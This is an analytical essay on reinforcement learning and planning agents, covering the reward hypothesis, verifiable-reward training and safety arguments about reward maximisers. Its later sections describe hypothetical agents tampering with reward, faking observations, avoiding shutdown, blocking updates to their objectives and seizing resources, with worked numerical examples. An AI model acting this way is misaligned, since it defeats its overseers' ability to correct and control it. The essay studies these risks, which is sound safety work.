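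A separate conjecture is that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will, in practice, develop general intelligence in complex environments. Only this conjecture supports reinforcement learning as a method. The hypothesis doesn't depend on how the agent works, so a planner with a good world model could also count as a good reward maximiser.

The paper proves neither claim. If an environment gives high reward only to agents with a certain ability, an agent that earns high reward has that ability, but this is nearly true by definition. The open questions are whether earning simple rewards in real environments requires the full range of abilities, and whether any learning algorithm can acquire them in a reasonable time. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how many trials learning will take, and they acknowledge that it will fail in some artificial environments. Their evidence comes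 from board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, which they describe as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that the paper repeats it instead of supporting it with specific evidence. The paper does cite working systems, and its pebble example includes a fairly definite prediction. But if a pebble-collecting agent developed only narrow abilities, a defender could always blame a weak algorithm or an overly simple environment. Roitblat's criticism therefore seems right about the hypothesis as a scientific claim. The conjecture is easier to test, because researchers can build learning agents and see what they learn to do.

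### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) turn these ideas into a research programme. They argue that human data is approaching its limit as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that it cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. An agent's own experience has no such limit, and it becomes more useful as the agent improves. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system.

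Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. Developers often train language models on human ratings of answers that nobody has acted on yet. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe without baking it. A grounded reward measures the result of acting on the answer, such as how much somebody enjoyed the cake. This difference matters most when the agent finds a good idea that the expert wouldn't recognise, because the expert would give it a low rating.

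An assistant serves people with different goals, so no single measurement would suit them all. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that is itself a neural network. In symbols, it could be

rₜ = f(uₜ, eₜ; ψ)

where eₜ stands for measurements of the environment, uₜ for the user's interactions with the agent and ψ for the network's parameters. For a user who wants to get fitter, f might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to maximise the total of r, while a second process adjusts ψ so that users report greater satisfaction.

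Suppose the courier robot's reward at first counts only parcels delivered, and parents complain that it drives through the playground. Their complaints change ψ so that passing close to a child lowers the reward, and the robot learns another route over its next deliveries. LeCun's planner would change its route at its next decision, but only after a designer had noticed the problem and chosen a weight. Silver and Sutton say that this kind of feedback can often correct a bad reward function gradually, but does not guarantee perfect alignment. Such feedback works only if people notice the harm in time and the agent does not learn to influence their reports.

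The function f returns a single number, however many measurements go into it. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal response to the 2021 paper, argues that one number cannot account for every aspect of intelligence, and recommends a vector of rewards with a separate entry for each objective. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) extends the criticism to safety.

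Suppose the courier has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. A weighted average never selects the third, balanced plan, because with any weights at least one of the others averages 5 or more. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can also express attitudes to risk, so it need not be a weighted average. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select the balanced plan, so one number can represent this preference, but somebody has to choose the formula before the agent learns from it. A vector that keeps speed and safety separate leaves the trade-off visible, and an agent can learn policies for several trade-offs from the same experience.

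### Planning in Sutton's programme

Neither Sutton nor Silver rejects planning. Sutton introduced Dyna, an architecture that learns a world model and plans with it, in 1990. In its simplest form, a Dyna agent does the following after each real action:

1. It updates the value of the action from the reward and the next state, as in ordinary Q-learning.
2. It records in its world model what followed the action.
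3. It picks a state and an action from its past, looks up the predicted result in the model and applies the same Q-learning update to it.
4. It repeats the third step a set number of times before acting again.

After the courier robot's first delivery, a Q-learner must drive the route many more times before all three junctions have accurate values. A Dyna agent can learn those values by replaying the three recorded steps overnight. Sutton and Barto's textbook compares the two approaches in a simulated maze with 47 positions. An agent that learned only from real steps needed about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. An agent that also replayed five recorded steps after each real step needed about five runs, and one that replayed 50 needed three.

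Sutton's more recent proposal is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. An option is a course of behaviour with its own stopping condition, such as "drive to the station". A model of an option predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way, so the agent can plan a long journey in a few large steps, much as LeCun's highest level plans the trip to Paris. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) reports that an OaK agent builds an internal world model, uses it to predict the long-term consequences of its behaviour, and keeps learning while it operates.

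Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to develop the idea. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that they hope to build an agent that runs on just 20 watts. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet against today’s*, in The Indian Express, adds that the lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. This requirement would still allow planning with a learned model.

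Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. By April 2026, the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, though it had no established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) described its plan as pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. The plan also includes world models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

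In design, these agents have much the same parts as LeCun's, including a world model, a planner, a value estimate and a policy. One disagreement is that LeCun wants the agent to learn mostly by observing, with trial and error as a backup, while Sutton wants it to learn from its own actions throughout its life. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton's reason as the "big world hypothesis": the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that the agent must keep updating its approximations.

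LeCun also disagrees with Silver and Sutton about the agent's objective. In his proposal, designers write intrinsic costs that learning cannot change, whereas Silver and Sutton take the reward from measurable events and let users' feedback reshape it. People still decide what counts as success in both approaches, but in LeCun's they make more of that decision before the agent starts work.

### Rewards from checked answers

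Developers of language models already use a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need a human rating for each answer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. A common form of the training goes as follows:

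1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with 77 and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a coding task, it would run tests instead.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.
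5. The adjusted model writes new answers, usually to other questions, and the process repeats.

For n answers y₁ to yₙ to a question x, the calculation is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

θ ← θ + α [ A₁ ∇ log π(y₁ | x; θ) + … + Aₙ ∇ log π(yₙ | x; θ) ]

This is the REINFORCE rule with the advantage in place of the return. The group average replaces the critic, so developers do not have to train a separate value function.

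Suppose the model writes four answers, one of them right. The average reward is 0.25.

| Final answer | Mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | None | 1 | +0.75 |
| 78 | Counts 1 as a prime | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | Leaves out 17 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 58 | Leaves out 19 | 0 | −0.25 |

If these were the only possible answers, each with a probability of 0.25 and its own adjustable preference, one update with a step size of 1 would raise the right answer's probability to 0.475 and lower the others to 0.175 each. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, here 0.43, giving about +1.73 and −0.58.

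In a real model, the update applies to every word of an answer. The checker tests only the result, so an unnecessary or mistaken step in the correct answer gets the same +0.75 as the steps that led to 77. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that developers therefore often select questions that the model answers correctly in about 20 to 80 per cent of attempts.

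DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a clear before-and-after comparison, though it dates from January 2025. The company trained a base model directly by reward, without first showing it worked solutions. In DeepSeek's original report, the base model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination on a single attempt, and the trained model solved 71.0 per cent. The network was the same, so the gain is due to the training. Some of the gain may reflect better presentation of answers, since the base model had not learned to answer in a set format. How much of a language model's ability comes from reward and how much from its earlier training is a separate question.

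Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a sign that the era of experience may have begun. That work carries out only part of their programme, because the training uses short, separate tasks and the network normally stops learning once people start to use it.

### The cost in trials

LeCun's objection that learning from reward takes too many trials also applies to RLVR. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, used 5 to 14 times as much computing to generate answers as to update the model. The number of trials also depends heavily on the model's starting ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only about 1.6 per cent of the time. Lambert notes that, according to several sources, this kind of training became viable only with base models from about 2024 on.

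Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn not only from its reward but also by predicting its observations, building a model for planning and watching other agents. They accept that efficient learning in complex environments is an unsolved problem, but argue that any broadly capable intelligence has to face it. Developers of language models have reduced the problem by first training models to imitate human text, a source of learning that Silver and Sutton want to move beyond.

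The objection is weakest where trials run in software. AlphaProof could produce 100 million proofs because a computer checked them. Trials with robots or drugs cannot be sped up in the same way. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this and add that the delay may naturally slow AI self-improvement. For physical tasks, LeCun's case for learning from observation first remains strong. Dyna's simulated trials can reduce the number of real trials needed, but only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

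### Tasks without a checker

Most work has no answer key, so a program that can confirm a sum cannot easily judge whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear or a business plan is wise. Lambert describes one response, in which developers now mix verifiable rewards with other kinds, including rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). This extends training to more tasks, but it brings back the human judgements that grounded rewards were supposed to replace.

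Silver and Sutton answer that the world is full of usable signals, including costs, error rates, exam results, sales and energy consumption. But these measurements are not always a good check of the agent's work. For example, Silver and Sutton propose that an agent working against global warming could be rewarded based on carbon dioxide levels. Those levels change slowly and depend on billions of people, so they would be almost no help in judging whether yesterday's action worked. A language tutor's reward from an exam is easier to trace to its lessons, but it may arrive months later and does not cover whatever the exam leaves out.

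## The case that both methods produce dangerous maximisers

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who criticised LeCun's cost function, groups LeCun's company with Sutton's and Silver's. All three want to build highly capable agents that choose actions by reinforcement learning, planning or both. Byrnes argues that, with the reward and cost functions people know how to write today, such agents would by default not care whether people live or die, and would act against people whenever doing so raised their score.

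### What the two methods share

Byrnes points out that no step in planning or reinforcement learning refers to what the designers meant by the score. A clever agent might understand their intentions perfectly, but that knowledge would be part of its model of the world and would not change the scoring function.

He objects to LeCun's cost function because nobody knows how to write one that would give a capable agent good motives, and the same objection applies to reward functions. If a supervisor gives reward by pressing a button, the agent can earn it by being helpful or by threatening the supervisor's family. "Cooperation" is too vague to program as a reward, and a network trained to grade behaviour would give high scores to some bizarre inputs, like the odd textures in his earlier example.

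This problem is familiar on a small scale. A student's evolutionary algorithm, a form of search, produced a program that won at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board by requesting moves so distant that the opposing programs crashed. Programmers can fix such failures as they appear, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the fix and plan around it.

A learned value function adds another risk. If part of the reward function has never produced a reward or penalty, the agent's learned values don't reflect it. A sufficiently self-aware agent might delete that part before it ever had an effect.

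Byrnes doesn't think disaster is certain. He believes the human brain also chooses voluntary actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. In *Reward Function Design*, he treats human social instincts as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist. If he is right about the brain, the danger comes from not knowing how to write such a function, and the same algorithms could be safe with one.

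He largely exempts today's language models because he thinks their behaviour comes mostly from imitating human text. To the extent that reinforcement learning shapes them, he thinks it makes them more ruthless. The exemption therefore depends on how much each kind of training shapes a model, and developers have already observed reward hacking in current models.

Real agents optimise their objectives only approximately, and some researchers deny that trained agents pursue reward at all. Byrnes replies that an agent can still be indifferent to people if it makes mistakes, has inconsistent preferences or wants something other than its reward. Having several goals would not help if they were all to make paperclips, staples and other office supplies. He expects that if developers built an agent with no goals, they would keep working until they had one that pursued long-term goals, because they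 want agents that can carry out inventive plans.

Byrnes also thinks that even if an agent started out kind by chance, a reward that depended on a supervisor's smiles would more probably teach it to seek smiles than to be kind, because smiles are a simpler concept and come closer in time to the reward. With these replies, his argument now depends on the claim that concern for people will not emerge unless designers know how to produce it, rather than on agents being perfect maximisers. That claim is plausible but unproven.

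### Goals that serve other goals

The argument from instrumental goals explains why an indifferent agent's plans might affect people often enough to do harm. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. The courier robot needs a charged battery and a working motor whichever door it has to reach, and it cannot deliver anything if somebody switches it off.

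Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would also protect their objectives, since an agent whose objective changes tomorrow will stop working towards today's. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea, now called the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims would help with many final goals in many situations.

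LeCun thinks that people who fear such agents are projecting human nature onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached the question without any assumptions about machine psychology. They took an environment as given and asked what the best policy would do under different reward functions. They defined the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

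POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the return of the best policy from state s, and E is an average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction converts a total over time into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A robot that can never leave its "off" state then has a power of 1/2, while one that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

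The main results compare rearrangements of a reward function, in which the same rewards go to different states. Suppose the courier robot can let its operator switch it off or drive on and park in any of three streets. It maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only the state where it ends up matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and "off" gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids being switched off. With 99 streets, the best policy avoids it in 99 per cent of rearrangements.

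Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another. Then, under some conditions on how the outcomes overlap, the first choice is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the second. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

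The proof holds however the agent finds its policy. A planner with a perfect model and a learner that has found the best policy face the same incentives. This supports the view that the objective matters more than the method.

However, the theorems assume that the agent fully observes a finite environment and follows an exactly optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. "Most reward functions" means most rearrangements of a reward function, all weighted equally, but designers choose rewards on purpose and could choose a rearrangement that rewards staying off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but suspect that useful rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

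They also show that an optimal agent need not seek power. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. They say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when an agent's pursuit of power disempowers others.

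*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal decision-makers to retargetable ones, meaning roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing some parameter. Any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. An explicit planner fits this description well because a new objective redirects it immediately. A new reward function redirects a learner only through further training, so the result's relevance to a trained policy depends on what that training produces.

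### How training could produce wants

Designers give a planner its objective, but a network's parameters encode no goal before training. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe how the network could acquire goals. Training strengthens whatever helps it succeed, which on hard and varied tasks includes steering persistently towards a result and finding ways around obstacles. They say that a network that does this behaves as if it wants things, whether or not it has feelings.

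Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a trained network to want what its trainers rewarded. Evolution selected people for reproduction partly by giving them a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has almost no calories. A network could similarly acquire wants that went along with success in training, then satisfy them in ways nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any such wants would give a powerful agent instrumental reasons to take resources that people need.

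This account does not require the agent to pursue reward, so evidence that trained agents ignore reward would not refute it. It also makes few specific predictions about which goals a particular network will develop. The evolutionary analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but it does not show how large the difference will be when trainers can examine the network and change the training.

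### When the agent has to infer its goal from reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes a more specific prediction about agents that learn about their goals from observations such as reward. A large reward is meant to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. But the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

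In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter use a magic box to illustrate the problem. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that reward equals the number on the box, and that reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent can test these hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.8 and the paper shows 1. If reward follows the box, the agent still receives 0.8, and if it follows the camera, the agent receives 1. Either way, the agent loses only the effort of placing the paper. It receives 1, which rules out the hypothesis that reward follows the box.

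From then on, the agent tries to keep a 1 in its camera's view forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen (2022) defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He also estimates how often each might fail among extremely advanced agents, and is deliberately generous to optimists.

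| Assumption | What could make it fail | Cohen's generous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It never asks where reward comes from | 10% chance of failing for at least 5% of agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers make it very cautious or keep it close to human behaviour | 40% chance for at least 40% |
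| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the reward signal itself | It knows only a narrow world, such as a chessboard | 25% chance for at least 35% |
| A test between the hypotheses is possible and cheap | It cares only about the near future | 30% chance for at least 30% |
| With enough possible actions, it can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Designers physically seal it off | 15% chance for at least 10% |
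| It can beat a weaker opponent when winning is possible | Agents never become that capable | 5% chance for at least 1% |

The first assumption is the most contested. Critics argue that training by reward need not produce an agent that tries to obtain reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces the score and then pursue that. He argues that an agent with this skill would discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. The example is convincing for agents that must learn new tasks from reward while they operate, but less so for a policy that has stopped learning and no longer observes reward.

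The third assumption is also open to doubt. Cohen accepts that a program that has only seen chess would probably favour the simple hypothesis that reward comes from winning, because the rival hypothesis has to describe a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. But he expects an agent that does economically useful work to have a model of the real world already, which makes the rival hypothesis easy to state.

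After adding guesses about laws, enforcement and careless developers, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at at least 39 per cent. That figure is only as reliable as those guesses. The list of assumptions is more useful because each one suggests something designers could change. For example, they could shorten an agent's horizon, which would leave it little time to recover the reward it gives up to run a test.

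### Predicted reward and modelled outcomes

Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward. Whether a planner has a reason to do it depends on which quantity it adds up in its simulations. Let ψₜ stand for the settings of the reward function at time t. A planner that decides at time k could maximise either of two totals over later times t:

Predicted reward: the sum of R(sₜ; ψₜ)

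Present objective: the sum of R(sₜ; ψₖ)

The first planner predicts the rewards it will actually receive, including those from a reward function it has altered. The second scores every simulated state with its current reward function, so changing the function later adds nothing to a plan's score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) traces the second design to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. Daniel Dewey discussed a version of it in 2011.

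Suppose the courier robot completes 0.8 deliveries per step on average and receives a reward of 1 for each. It could instead spend 10 steps breaking into the dispatch computer, with no reward during that time, and then receive a reward of 1 at every step without making any more deliveries. Over a horizon of h steps, making deliveries earns 0.8h and tampering earns h − 10. Tampering therefore earns more when 0.2h exceeds 10, which means a horizon of more than 50 steps.

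| Horizon (steps) | Reward from honest work | Reward from tampering | Deliveries if honest | Deliveries if tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 0 |

A planner tampers at horizons of 60 and 100 if it predicts its reward, but never if it counts deliveries in its world model. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ, the reward-predicting planner tampers when γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.8, which means γ is above about 0.978.

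More generally, if honest work earns a reward of r per step and tampering takes d steps, the threshold is d / (1 − r). Increasing r to 0.95 raises the threshold to 200 steps, and if honest work earns the maximum of 1, the robot gains nothing by tampering. But this assumes the honest reward is secure. If the robot predicts that somebody may one day stop the reward, it again has a reason to take control of it, as in the camera example.

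A Q-learner has the same incentive but cannot calculate the benefit in advance. If it explores on one step in ten, choosing at random among four actions, the chance that it takes ten particular exploratory actions in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁶. It would find a three-action shortcut about once in 64,000 attempts. Once it found a shortcut that gave more reward, its updates would favour that shortcut.

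### False observations

An agent that scores outcomes by its present objective has no incentive to rewrite its reward function, but it may still be able to feed that function false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination and stops driving. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme case, the delusion box, which lets an agent control everything it observes. A courier that counts deliveries as they appear on its camera could put a photograph of a delivered parcel in front of the lens.

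One remedy is to score the agent's whole history of actions and observations, which Dewey called observation-utility maximisation. The objective could then give a low score to a history that includes placing the photograph. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy, scoring the agent's beliefs about the state of the world. A robot that knows it has covered its own lens does not believe that it has delivered the parcel, so the trick does not raise its score.

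Everitt and colleagues show that the second remedy works only if the objective can correctly read the agent's beliefs. This becomes difficult when the world model keeps learning, because a later version may represent the same belief differently. Byrnes raised the same problem about LeCun's fixed costs.

Cohen doubts that either remedy would work in practice. He argues that designers cannot write a function that correctly maps every history of actions and observations to what it implies about the world, so an advanced agent could build helpers that supply it with high-scoring observations. Everitt and colleagues disagree with him mostly about feasibility. They claim only that suitable functions exist under their assumptions, and they leave open whether anyone can build one.

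### Why a planner might resist correction

A planner that never tampers with its reward may still resist a new objective. To illustrate Omohundro's argument with numbers, suppose the operators intend to switch the courier robot from deliveries to collecting litter after 20 steps, and blocking the update would take the robot 5 steps. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the robot predicts 20 × 0.8 = 16 deliveries if it accepts the update and 95 × 0.8 = 76 if it blocks it, so it blocks the update.

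The calculation changes if the robot plans as though it will always choose actions by its present objective. It then predicts 80 deliveries if it leaves the update alone and 76 if it spends five steps blocking the update, so it has no reason to interfere. When the update arrives, the robot starts planning for litter. The design works because the robot's predictions ignore the fact that the update will change its objective.

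Everitt and colleagues compare these designs in a small grid world where the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by visiting the user, and it can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

| Design | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Predicts its future reward | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
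| Uses its present objective and allows for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present objective and ignores later changes | Does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended objective | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The third design also depends on assumptions. For example, if other people can see the robot's objective, the robot may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also doesn't protect a good objective from accidental changes. The fourth design can plan ahead for corrections, but it may ignore one that it judges uninformative, and it could interrogate the user by force to learn what they want.

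## The case that reward-trained agents are not maximisers

An agent that puts a photograph in front of its camera, or blocks an update to its objective, has compared the results of its options and chosen the one that scores highest. A policy trained by reward may never make that comparison. Alex Turner, who worked on the power-seeking theorems, came to believe that the classical arguments describe explicit planners and apply poorly to trained policies. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) that training by reward does not generally produce agents that try to get reward.

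Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. A courier robot like this would rather have the dispatch computer record a delivery it never made than make a delivery that goes unrecorded. A robot that is simply disposed to deliver parcels also earns a lot of reward, but that doesn't make it a reward optimiser. A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

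### What reward does in the update

In the REINFORCE rule, the return only scales a change to the network's weights, and the training program does this scaling outside the network. The network takes the state as input and can become very good at its task without representing reward. Turner therefore treats reward as a tool that shapes a network, and thinks it is a mistake to read the reward function as a description of what the network will value.

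The update also depends only on what the agent has tried. Suppose pressing a button on the dispatch computer gives a reward of 100, while a delivery gives 10. If the robot never presses the button during training, it ends up with the same weights as if the button gave no reward.

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the best policy, but only if it explores everything. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. People learn from reward too, and they do not travel across the world for a drug they have never taken just because it would be extremely rewarding.

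An update strengthens different tendencies depending on what the network was computing at the time. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen its tendency to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing it would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. This gives a robot that steers towards clean rooms a reason not to press the button.

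Training for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because it selects equally for pursuing anything that always comes with reward. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects just as strongly. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction, but people do not spend their lives maximising their number of descendants.

The argument has a gap at the second step. A network uses the same weights in many situations, so strengthening one behaviour can make similar behaviours more likely, even if the network has never tried them. The update rule does not determine whether pressing a reward button is similar enough to the network's past behaviour to become more likely in this way.

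### Shards and their safety

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of what training produces. A shard is a set of computations that past reward has strengthened and that activates in situations like those where the reward arrived. The courier robot might have one shard that steers it towards doors when it carries a parcel, another that steers it to a charger when its battery is low, and a third that slows it down near children. Its behaviour depends on which shards the situation activates and how strongly each one influences the choice. The robot may still plan, but its shards determine which plans it considers, and no single function has to rank every possible outcome.

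Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reached similar conclusions from the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. With enough computing, a direct optimiser can act in ways arbitrarily different from anything it did before, so designers can make it safe only through its objective. Extra computing only brings an amortised optimiser closer to the answers in its training. If those answers are rarely unsafe, it should become safer, and the main danger is bad generalisation. Millidge therefore expects amortised agents to stay closer to their past behaviour and to have fewer sudden jumps in ability. He thinks designers should pay as much attention to the training data as to the reward.

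This reasoning works best for imitation learning, where designers can inspect the answers in advance. A reward-trained agent generates its own cases, and each update changes what it tries next. If the agent finds an unsafe shortcut that earns high reward, the shortcut becomes one of the "good answers". Commenters also objected that a network trained to imitate people who plan may have to plan itself. Millidge accepted that this could happen but thought current architectures made it hard. Researchers have since found some evidence of planning inside trained networks.

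### Agents that search for their evaluator's mistakes

Turner also argues, with Garrett Baker, that designers should avoid building agents whose only aim is to find the plan an evaluator rates highest. Such an agent benefits from any plan the evaluator overrates, so it in effect searches for the evaluator's mistakes.

He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the son comes to care about working hard, and in the other he cares about how his mother would rate his plans. At first both sons study. Then the second son notices that his mother, who has a crush on his gym teacher, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he spends more time near the teacher and less on his work. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find a string of symbols that made her rate a plan at ten million.

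The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to choose one that its evaluator has overrated. Suppose an evaluator wrongly scores one worthless plan in a million at 100 and accurately scores the rest at 10 or less. An agent that considers three plans per decision will meet such a mistake in about three decisions per million. An agent that considers ten million will almost always find one and choose it. LeCun's planner has this weakness unless its cost function is accurate for every plan it can reach.

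Turner notes that the difficulty is just as great for simple goals, such as making diamonds or moving one strawberry, which suggests that it comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values. Giving suspicious plans a low score does not remove the difficulty, because recognising every such plan amounts to writing a correct evaluator. He proposes instead using the evaluator only in training, to produce an agent that aims to make diamonds rather than to get high scores for its plans.

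Byrnes objected that this only hides the problem, because the programmers still have to train the right values into the agent. If they get those values slightly wrong, the agent will regard what they would call an exploit as a clever idea. He thinks Turner's argument rules out only simple, fixed evaluators. Other critics pointed out that considering just two or three plans is no protection in itself, because everything then depends on the process that proposed them. Turner replied that he opposes only designs that require an evaluator to withstand unlimited search, not planning itself.

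His argument shows that a designed objective becomes riskier as search improves, but not that reward training will produce the first son rather than the second. If an evaluator rewards wrong answers in training, a policy can learn to produce them even if it never searches for the evaluator's mistakes.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

A robot that only delivers parcels can do well with habits specific to parcels. An agent that has to write code, prove theorems and answer questions might do better by working out what the grader will reward and supplying it, because that habit works on every task. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that many different tasks could all reinforce this kind of reasoning.

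*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the idea into a simple model. On each task, the agent reasons about reward with probability p and then earns s on average. Otherwise it relies on local skill and earns l. Its expected reward is

J = p s + (1 − p) l

Let p be the probability that the agent seeks reward, s its success rate when it does, and l its success rate when it relies on local skill. If each is controlled by its own log-odds parameter, gradient ascent raises the parameter for p in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l) and the parameter for l in proportion to (1 − p) l (1 − l). If p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3, these values are about 0.003 and 0.21. The parameter for local skill therefore rises 70 times as fast, and l may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common. But if progress in reward-seeking carries over fully to other tasks and progress in local skill does not carry over at all,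 training on 70 such tasks makes the two rates equal.

In the model's simulations, reward-seeking takes over once the number of different tasks passes a threshold, which is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage early on and that it transfers to other tasks at least as well as local skill does. Nobody has yet measured the early advantage or the transfer in a way that would test the model. *Physics of RL* accepts that reward-seeking need not emerge even with unlimited training, since an agent could in principle memorise a good action for every situation. A commenter added that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, so training could favour other general skills instead.

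### Model-free training that produces planners

The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks Turner's conclusion covers only a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents. He argues that model-free learning is the first stage of a process that ends in model-based learning. One of his examples is evolution, which has no model but produced animals that learn and plan. He also cites DeepMind experiments by Bhoopchand and colleagues (2023), in which a model-free algorithm trained agents that could learn new behaviour by imitation within a single episode. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the dispute, asks for theorems or experiments that would show who is right.

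Turner and Branwen disagree even about AlphaZero. Turner argues that it does not directly optimise reward, because most of its strength comes from a learned estimate of how good each position is. Branwen replies that the network only saves computation. If the search continues to the end of the game, the actual result replaces the estimate. When they are ahead, programs of this kind give up pieces or territory to make victory safer, because their reward depends only on winning, not on the margin.

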